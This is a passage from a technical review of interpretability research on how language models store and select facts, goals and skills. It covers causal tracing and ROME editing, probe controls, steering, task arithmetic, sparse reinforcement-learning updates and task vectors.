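Removing the plan lowered the success rate, and repeating it every five steps made the models follow it more closely and fix more bugs. Models did worse with a bad plan than with none. Even sensible extra steps could hurt if they did not fit the model's usual way of working, which suggests that the written plan conflicted with what the model had learnt. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) finds that written instructions also control coding agents only loosely in public software projects. On average, the agents complied with 59.8% of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked against their work, and they tended to follow a given instruction either always or never.

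### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model that reads "sea: mer, bread: pain, house:" will probably continue with "maison". This is called *in-context learning*, although the weights stay the same, so under the definitions above the information is generated rather than learnt. Some researchers, however, describe it as an implicit change to the weights.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the description is mathematically exact. Let W be the first weight matrix of an MLP layer. Let a be the vector it receives from the attention heads without the examples, and a′ the vector it receives with them. (This leaves out the residual stream, which they treat separately.) Now remove the examples and add this to W:

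ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a equals Wa′, and the corrected layer produces the same output for a as the original layer does for a′. For example, if W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, then ΔW = 4, and both (W + ΔW)a and Wa′ equal 6. The correction has rank 1, the smallest rank a LoRA correction can have. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs from the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

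However, the network never computes this correction, which differs for each token at which it makes a prediction. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the examples' effect with a single fixed correction in a one-layer transformer, but they conclude that in general no fixed correction reproduces it exactly. The examples instead change the activations, including compact ones, known as function vectors, that encode a task.

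A stronger claim is that in-context learning works like gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that gradient descent on a whole set of examples ignores their order, whereas shuffling eight examples changed the predictions of the language model LLaMA-7B. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) replies that order does matter if gradient descent processes the examples one at a time. Either way, deleting the examples from the prompt removes what the model got from them, but a change to the weights would remain.

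### Skill files and to-do lists

AI companies also use "skill" for a folder that an agent can use to do a particular kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes one for working with PDFs. The skill's name and a short description go into the system prompt. If the model judges the skill relevant, it reads the main instructions, and then a second file if it has to fill in a form. It can also extract the form fields by running a script, which it doesn't have to read. The instructions work only because the model has learnt to follow instructions, while the script runs the same way every time.

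The origin of these files can matter even when their location is the same. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skill files that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents in three of these combinations wrote their own skill files first, their success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than without any files. Some of the agents' files contained confident errors, some went unread, and writing them took effort away from the task. The comparison therefore partly reflects the quality of the files and the effort of writing them, and better files from a model might give better results.

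A skill file also has no effect unless the agent opens it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually found the relevant files when these came with the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports smaller gains when agents had to search a large collection. *SkillCore* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of the runs it examined contained a successful skill load followed by further actions.

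To-do lists can combine a built-in requirement to plan with a generated plan. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the system prompt instructs the model to write a list before any task of about three or more steps, and the surrounding software shows the model the list again before every turn. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), the agent shows its plan to the user, and the software copies the steps into a to-do list once the user approves them. A person can check or change such a plan without interpretability tools, which is also part of the appeal of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

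### Generated text that becomes weights

Developers can also train a model so that it no longer needs the file. *SKILL0* (2026) describes a method that supplies skill files during reinforcement learning and removes them when the agent is in use. A common alternative is to have the model write demonstrations while it can see the file, then fine-tune it on those demonstrations without the file. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) notes that if a demonstration refers to the file's guidance, this fine-tuning trains the model to cite instructions it cannot see.

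*SkillScaffold* (2026) tested whether the files' contents had moved into the weights. It retested the model later in training, without the files, on training tasks where they had helped early on. The success rate without files rose by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points on four benchmarks, although the gain on one could have been chance. Ordinary practice on the same tasks could account for some of the improvement.

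The information in such a model was first built in, then generated, then learnt. An engineer wrote the file, the model generated demonstrations from it, and training put the result into the weights. The agent on the number line can go through the last two steps as well. Suppose a developer records the instruction-following network as it obeys "go to 3" from many starting points, then fine-tunes it on those moves with the instruction removed. The network may now go to 3 without any instruction, in which case deleting the original text would no longer send it elsewhere.

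## What it takes to show that something is stored in a place

"The goal is stored in layer 12" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own experiment.

| What "stored here" can mean | Test |
|---|---|
| The information is *decodable* here | A probe predicts it from the activations here, on new inputs |
| Behaviour *depends* on this place | Ablating the place changes the behaviour |
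| Changing the information here *redirects* behaviour | Patching or steering here changes the behaviour as the researcher predicted |
| The place is *editable* | Changing the weights here changes the behaviour lastingly, across different wordings, and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |

None of these results guarantees the others. Suppose the agent on the number line reads "go to 3", computes two copies of the goal, a = 3 and b = 3, and moves by sign(a − x), where the activation x holds the agent's position. A probe can read the 3 from b perfectly, but ablating or overwriting b doesn't affect how the agent moves, because it never uses b.

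If we add a rule that the agent uses b whenever a is 0, ablating a by setting it to 0 no longer has any effect, but overwriting a with −2 still sends the agent to −2.

The position x contains no information about the goal when the agent sets out. The agent still depends on x, because it would move right forever if x were stuck at 0. Adding 5 to x at every step sends the agent to −2, as the earlier bias of −5 does, but building that change into the weights would also shift every other destination.

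### What a probe can learn by itself

A network's activations usually preserve much of its input, whether or not later layers use it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The probe's accuracy then reflects what the probe has learnt rather than what the network has learnt.

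Their remedy is a *control task*. In studying whether ELMo, a 2018 language model, encodes parts of speech, they also gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learnt these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

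Suppose a large probe on a maze agent's activations predicts which of four corners the agent is heading for, with 90% accuracy. For the control task, the researcher assigns each maze layout a random corner, then tests the probe on the same layouts with new starting squares. If the probe scores 86% on the control, its selectivity is only 4 points, and it may have memorised the layouts. A linear probe that scores 88% on the real task and 38% on the control has a selectivity of 50 points, which is much better evidence that the activations make the corner easy to read.

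The researcher should also train linear probes on the raw picture of the maze and on the activations of the same network before it was trained. If these probes score 84% and 85% (also invented), training the network has added little to what a linear probe can read from the picture. In the game Craftax, some probes on an agent's activations did no better than probes on its observation.

Hewitt and Liang's results show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5.

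They also tried an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on this network, almost the same as the 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer. Memorising words was harder for probes on the trained layer, so their accuracy probably depended more on something ELMo had learnt. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the layer had learnt nothing about parts of speech.

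Low selectivity does not prove that a probe is bad. Random tags are easy to learn from any activations that keep words distinct, so a high score on them can reflect the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe's 74.5% score on random tags made it look like the least selective in the comparison, but other tests suggested the opposite.

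A control also has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling labels only among activations at the same position gave the controls the same positional information, and all 50 probes still beat them. To check their rhyme probes, Ma and Rui used ordinary text, where nothing forces a model to prepare a particular word. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead in that text did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

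These controls test only whether information can be decoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations actually encode a property, but the network may still not use it. For example, Ma and Rui could decode rhymes at line breaks in many models that did not use them there.

### The dispute over where models store facts

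The best-known dispute about storage dates from 2022 and 2023, and concerns language models that are now old and small. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. They ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, they saved all the activations.
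2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one clean activation.

The effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the output of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject as the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

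They then tried to change facts there, with a method called ROME. It treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. Let k be the layer's key for the Space Needle, and v an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". Leaving out a factor that limits interference with other facts, the new matrix is

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

Multiplying this matrix by k gives exactly v, and the change has rank 1.

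Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After each edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially all the original prompts and 96.4% of the reworded ones. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer was just as effective on the original prompts, but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing had found large effects. Tracing had also found large effects in late-layer attention at the last token of the prompt, but edits there made the model repeat the new statement without generalising.

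This looked like strong confirmation that tracing had found where the facts were stored. But Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. For each one, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

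(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

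Those percentages need some care because ROME scored above 96% on average at eight of the nine layers tested, all but the last, which left little variation among those eight for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where the choice of layer explained less. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which closely copies the tracing experiment.

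Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. The two results are compatible because causal tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing measures where a change to the weights can override it.

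Later work has supported this distinction, though tracing can still be useful. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects and editing success correlated at 0.98 across the layers of one model, LLaDA, but at 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had fallen.

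Tracing can also give different results for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. In *Moir* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3 to follow instructions moved the tracing peak from layer 8 to layer 14. Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit, but some now test the choice directly. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, reproduced causal tracing on the small model Gemma-2-2B and compared edits to 1,000 facts in eight groups of layers.

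### Edits that work in arbitrary places

The same problem affects steering. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated an experiment that used probes to find 16 attention heads associated with truthfulness among the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. Adding a "truthful" direction to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same at 16 random heads worked much worse and often had no noticeable effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that the chosen heads were special.

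Wang and Veitch then trained the best rank-1 edit they could find for each set of heads, changing only the heads in that set. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as editing every head, but editing the random heads often worked equally well. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough on their own, although none of the five had high probing accuracy.

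An optimised edit can supply information that a place never held, much as adding 5 to x redirects the agent on the number line. Patching is less prone to this because it inserts only activations the network computed for another input, but patching x could still move the agent by changing where it appears to be. Redirecting the system competently is therefore not enough to show that a place holds a goal. A researcher should also check whether equally strong edits elsewhere have the same effect, and whether the original goal can be decoded from the place she changed.

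Wang and Veitch studied one behaviour in one model, and truthful answering may be unusually easy to induce. Even so, any steering experiment could include their comparison with random heads, since it takes little extra work.

### Backup components

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because later layers can compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a language model with seven billion weights while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

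Researchers had already seen such "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small and suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found the same effect in a model trained without it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect for single heads in several families of models. The paper compares what a head adds directly to the right answer's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If the head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount varies greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing the head raises the logit.

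Some of this repair needs no backup component. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and everything that remains comes out larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of the repair.

A researcher who finds that ablating a component has little effect should check the component's direct contribution to the output and try ablating it together with its likely backups.

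### Interventions outside the normal range

An ablation can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no input would produce. Setting a head's output to zero can do this, because the output may never be near zero in ordinary use. In one small model, Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head could raise the right answer's logit even though the head had been contributing to that answer. They mostly used *resample ablation* instead, which replaces a component's output with its output on an unrelated input. Each replacement is then realistic, but its combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

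An intervention can also be too weak to show an effect. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered small models with the difference between their activations for France and Germany, and could change the answer "Paris" to "Berlin". Below about 1.2 times that difference, the next one or two layers absorbed most of the change. A researcher who tried only weaker steering would have concluded that the direction had no effect. Testing a range of strengths is more informative, especially alongside a check that the network still performs well on other tasks.

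The result can also depend on the method. Jacopin tried six standard methods for changing which rhyme Gemma 2 2B would write, and none worked. Steering sparse features instead raised the probability of a chosen word from about one in 20 million to 0.457, so the six failures were poor evidence that the model contained nothing that could be changed to alter the rhyme.

### Information spread over many parts

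Testing components one at a time can miss information that several of them carry together. Ma and Rui patched attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the only model they tested that used its rhyme information there. No single head had a measurable effect, and patching the three heads that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing. Patching five heads switched 46% of the completions to the other rhyme, nearly three-quarters of the 63% that switched when they replaced the whole residual stream at the best layer.

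A model can also store information about one subject in different places, depending on the information's form. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules that GPT-J had learnt. The effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for instances. Editing only the early layers might change how the model states a rule but not how it applies the rule.

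### A checklist for localisation claims

1. **Which claim does the experiment test?** A probe shows that information is decodable, but shows nothing about whether the network uses it.
2. **Does the probe beat simple alternatives?** These include a probe on the raw input, a probe on an untrained network, and a control task that allows the same shortcuts.
3. **Do equally strong interventions fail elsewhere?** If random places work as well, the chosen place is not special.
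4. **Could other components hide the effect?** Compare direct contributions with ablation results, and test groups of components as well as single ones.
5. **Are the inserted activations realistic?** Look for replacements taken from real runs, several strengths, and evidence that the network's other abilities survive.
6. **If nothing happened, could the method have worked?** It should succeed on something similar in the same network.
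7. **Does the result hold case by case?** An average over many facts or tasks may not tell you where to find any one of them, and rewording the input should not move the result far.
8. **If the claim concerns a lasting edit, did anyone test the edit itself?** It should survive new wordings, leave related behaviour alone, and work better at the claimed location than at others.

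## Skills in weights and the activations that select them

When a developer fine-tunes a language model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, the difference between the old and new weights contains every change that training made. Researchers can start looking for the skill there, but they will not find all of it, because the changes work only in combination with the original weights, which already hold most of what the model knows about English.

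### Grafting a skill

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, asked how much of that list a model needs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether a passage answers a question. They then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights into the original model and left the rest as they were:

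grafted weights = old weights + mask × (new weights − old weights)

The mask has a 1 for every weight they copied and a 0 for every other weight. There are too many possible masks to try them all, so they learnt one by gradient descent. They started with the 0.001% of weights that had moved furthest in fine-tuning, let each entry of the mask vary smoothly between 0 and 1, and took 100 steps towards masks that made the grafted model better at the task.

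The resulting masks covered at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500 numbers. On each of the 12 tasks with larger training sets, the grafted model kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's score. For film reviews, accuracy was 92.3% after fine-tuning and 92.4% after grafting. For matching questions with passages, it fell from 88.0% to 84.7%. Comparing raw scores makes grafting look slightly better than it is, because a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. If the original model was only guessing about the passages, fine-tuning added 38 points and the graft restored 34.7 of them, or 91%.

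Copying an equally small random set of weights worked much worse, and so did copying the weights that had moved furthest. How far a weight moves in training is a poor guide to how much it matters. Grafted models were also less overconfident. On tasks that compare two pieces of text, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 13.2 points to 3.6. When the text was very different from the training data, such as reviews for a model trained on news articles, grafted models did at least five points better than fully fine-tuned ones. This suggests that the changes to the other weights had partly fitted the quirks of the dataset.

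Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learnt a separate mask for each task. The masks hardly overlapped, and grafting the weights for one task helped only with that task and a few similar ones. This selectivity is better evidence of localisation than accuracy on a single task, because it shows that the grafts do different things. Grafting the weights for several tasks together kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks.

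However, the result depends on how the model learnt the task. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. When they trained a model on one task with AdamW, a more widely used procedure, no small graft worked well unless they added a penalty for changing weights. In models trained on eight tasks with AdamW, grafts worked even without the penalty.

The mask could also hold some of the skill. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to pick takes about 125,000 bits, and the search picked them by checking which weights helped with the task. Wang and Veitch's optimised edits to attention heads raised the same problem. The good results on unfamiliar text count against this explanation, since a mask that only memorised the training set should not help there. A stricter test would be to exclude the chosen weights and search again. If the second search also succeeded, the first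 set of weights would be sufficient for the task but not unique. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) reports that a different way of searching for masks gives similar scores on language tasks, so the finding does not depend on one search procedure.

### Adding and subtracting skills

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used the whole weight difference instead of a small part of it. They call this difference a "task vector", but other researchers use that name for a kind of activation, so "weight difference" is clearer. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the differences that fine-tuning on various tasks made to the same base model, then

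new weights = base weights + λ × (D₁ + D₂ + …)

The number λ sets the strength, and the researchers choose it by testing a few values on held-out data. They subtract a skill by putting a minus sign in front of its difference.

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its base weights are (1, 1). Task A uses the input (1, 0) and needs the output 3, while task B uses the input (0, 1) and needs the output 5. Fine-tuning on A changes the weights to (3, 1), a difference of (2, 0). Fine-tuning on B changes them to (1, 5), a difference of (0, 4). Adding both differences to the base weights gives (3, 5), which gets both tasks right although nobody trained a network on both. Subtracting A's difference from the base weights gives (−1, 1). This moves the output on A from 1 to −1, further from the correct 3, and leaves the output on B at 1.

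Ilharco and colleagues found much the same in real models. About 4.8% of the passages that GPT-2 Large wrote were toxic, and fine-tuning it on toxic comments raised this to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model lowered its rate from 4.8% to 0.8% and made it only slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on polite comments lowered the rate only to 1.8%, and adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

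They also tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across eight image-recognition tasks, subtracting the weight difference for a task lowered the largest model's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Its accuracy on a general image benchmark fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, the same drop as after a random change. Because subtraction took both GPT-2 and CLIP well below where they had started, fine-tuning must have moved the weights along directions that already affected how well, or how often, the original models did these things.

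Adding the differences together also worked. Models that combined the differences for two image tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%.

These results require that each task's difference has little effect on the other tasks. *Model Merging* (2026), a review of such methods, states that it is enough for each difference to change the network's output only on inputs from its own task. The two-weight network meets this condition, because A's difference of (2, 0) doesn't change the output on B's input (0, 1). Now suppose that B instead uses the input (1, 1) and needs the output 6. The same difference of (0, 4) still solves B, since 1 + 5 = 6. But the combined weights (3, 5) output 8, because A's difference now changes the output on B's input too.

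In this second case the two differences are still perpendicular. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes addition as relying on nearly perpendicular changes, and *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that forcing changes to be perpendicular during fine-tuning reduces interference. The example shows why perpendicular changes may help but not be enough, since interference depends on how each change acts on the inputs of the other tasks.

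Pretraining may explain why large networks meet the condition at least roughly. Favero (2025), in the doctoral thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, argues from experiments that pretrained models have a modular structure. Different directions in their weights affect what they do on different kinds of input, so moving the weights along one direction leaves most other behaviour unchanged. *Model Merging* adds that networks with random weights lack this property and that it comes from large-scale pretraining. On this account, fine-tuning can add a skill in a separable form only because pretraining has already separated the relevant kinds of input.

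A simpler explanation would be that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly, as the two-weight network does. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested this by replacing fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations. The linear versions were better at subtraction but noticeably less accurate after addition, so the nonlinear part of the network was also contributing. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) still calls the reasons such merging works "poorly understood".

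### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training on rewards or preferences. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learnt to reason by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, kept 86% of its weights unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

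They then repeated the training in two cases, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Every weight ended up within 0.0001 of its value in the first run. The restricted model also did slightly better, scoring 72.2% instead of 69.8% on a mathematics test in one case. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

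Mukherjee and colleagues think reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged mainly because it trains a model on text much like what it already writes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged, compared with only about 7% when models learnt preferences from text unlike their own.

Later studies confirmed the contrast between the two kinds of training but challenged what it means. Most language models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, while a typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that each training step computes an adjustment for about 99% of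 the weights, but that about 99% of the weights look unchanged after rounding. The training software keeps a more precise copy in which small adjustments accumulate, so the stored value of the 0.02 weight would change after about 26 steps in the same direction.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate so that individual steps were large enough to survive rounding, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also objected that Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, because the stored value of a very small weight can change by less than that. Using a stricter measure, Zhu and colleagues found that 53.8% of the weights in the mathematics model DeepScaleR were unchanged, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found 77.4% using the fixed threshold. Even with the stricter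 measure, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for fine-tuning on examples.

Rounding is not the full explanation, because the original model also influences where visible changes appear, whatever it goes on to learn. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights and were trained by reinforcement learning on different data with various algorithms. The visible changes fell in similar stripes across the weight matrices. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) found a similar overlap in a comparison that included a method in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. The shared positions were 2.3 to 3.1 times as common as chance would predict.

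### Why a sparse change need not be a localised skill

Reinforcement learning does not seem to put a skill in a small part of the network. In one model with eight billion weights, Mukherjee and colleagues found that 18.6% had changed, or about 1.5 billion, whereas the grafts in RoBERTa had fewer than 8,500. The changes were also spread across nearly every weight matrix, with a similar share in each layer, and almost all the update matrices had nearly the highest rank possible.

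In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested whether it matters which weights are trained. Before training, they picked 1% of a model's weights at random and froze the rest. They did this with 20 random sets for each task, in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights that learnt to solve mathematics problems or to sort names. Nearly all the sets did as well as training every weight, or better, although any two sets had almost no weights in common. Results stayed close to those of full training down to about 0.05% of the weights and collapsed somewhere below 0.01%. Training a random 1% also worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first or the last layer.

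Adewuyi and colleagues explain this with an estimate that only about 44 directions in weight space had much effect on the model's behavior in one of their tasks. If each direction involves many weights, almost any large enough sample of weights can produce movement along all 44. Their models were small. Training a random subset of weights also collapsed more often than ordinary training, so the method is less reliable than the average scores suggest.

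Adewuyi and colleagues' result is compatible with Panigrahi and colleagues' finding that random sets of weights did badly, because the two experiments tested different things. Panigrahi and colleagues grafted weights from a model that had already been trained, which tests where ordinary training put a skill. Adewuyi and colleagues trained only a random subset of the weights, so those weights could adjust to being the only ones that changed. This tests where training could put a skill, which seems to be almost anywhere. Similarly, ROME could insert facts in many layers where causal tracing had not found them.

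The form of the weight change can vary just as much. Thinking Machines matched the performance of full reinforcement learning with rank-1 corrections, which can change every entry of a matrix but only along one direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning visibly changes a minority of entries, and those changes span almost every direction. If both methods make a network equally good at mathematics, we can learn little about how it does mathematics from the pattern of changed weights.

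Wu and colleagues add that separate runs may not find the same solution even when they change many of the same weights. They compared pairs of models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning from the same starting point. In almost every layer, the two models' changes were nearly perpendicular. Changes to the same weights can be perpendicular, as (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) are for two weights. Every standard method they tried for merging two such models worsened performance on school mathematics problems, while merging two models that had learnt from examples improved it.

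That comparison is somewhat uneven, because the models that had learnt from examples started weaker and had more room to improve. Perpendicular changes also cannot fully explain the result, because Ilharco and colleagues found that their weight differences were close to perpendicular too, and adding those worked well. Wu and colleagues suggest that each run of reinforcement learning produces a different fragile shortcut. If so, a researcher who found where an ability was stored after one run would have to start again with the next.

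### How a prompt calls up a skill

In-context learning gets a model to perform a task without changing its weights. If a model completes the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, tall →" with "short", its weights must already contain the ability to produce opposites, and something in the prompt must activate that ability.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often compresses the examples in its prompt into a single activation vector, which they call a *task vector*. This vector and the new input word are together enough to determine the model's answer.

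To extract a task vector, a researcher gives the model several prompts with examples of the same task and records the residual stream at the last arrow, in a chosen layer. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) explains that researchers usually average the results over many prompts, which keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly cancels out the particular words. The researcher then inserts the average at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →". If the model answers "slow", the vector has replaced the examples.

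*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) describes one such experiment, in which a model had to copy the first of two numbers, as in "5@7=5", from prompts that did not state the task in words. The experiment used 100 prompts with 60 examples each to obtain a vector for every layer. It then inserted each vector at the equals sign of 100 new problems without examples, and kept the vector that gave the highest accuracy as the task vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector succeeds if a model given the vector but no examples does nearly as well as it does with examples, and better than it does with neither.

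Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with a different method in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They used a form of activation patching to find which attention heads carry information about the task from the examples to the place where the model answers. A small number of heads carried most of this information, and together their outputs make up a *function vector*. Inserting it in the middle layers made models perform the task on isolated words and in ordinary prose quite unlike the original lists of examples.

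Todd and colleagues also found that many function vectors encode what kind of answer to give, so a vector for capital cities might make the names of cities more likely. But a vector rebuilt from that information alone did not work, so a function vector must also encode something about how the answer depends on the input. In some cases, adding two function vectors made the model perform a more complex task that combined their tasks.

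*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that earlier work found function vectors hold up well when a prompt is reworded, but tend to form in the middle layers and vary in effectiveness with the choice of layer. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) says that how the vectors form and work is still poorly understood, and conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, one vector should be good at conveying a rule that all the examples share, such as "give the opposite", but bad at conveying an arbitrary code in which "cat" means "seven" and "door" means "blue", because a sum would mix the separate pairs together. For such a code, the model would have to keep attending to the examples.

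### The stored procedure and the signal that selects it

The weights hold the procedure for finding opposites, and the task vector selects it from the many procedures the model could apply. The vector cannot contain a dictionary of opposites, and inserting it into a network with random weights would not make that network produce opposites. The instruction-following agent on the number line has the same two parts, its weights and the activation a = 3.

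An experiment can separate the two by giving the model more than one cue for the same task. If the division is clean, removing each part should have these effects:

| What the researcher removes | Prompt with examples of opposites | Instruction to "write the opposite" | Task vector inserted, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that carry the signal from the examples | Fails | May still work | Works |
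| Weights that produce opposites | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A researcher who tested only prompts with examples would see the same failure in both rows and might wrongly conclude that the attention heads store the skill, when they only help select it.

A task vector also comes close to being a goal under the definition used here. Replacing the vector for opposites with one for French translation switches the model to the new task, which it still performs competently. But a goal sets an outcome, which a system with that goal can usually reach by more than one route. A vector that makes the model write one kind of word selects a procedure, and its effect is not evidence that the model would find another way if that procedure failed.

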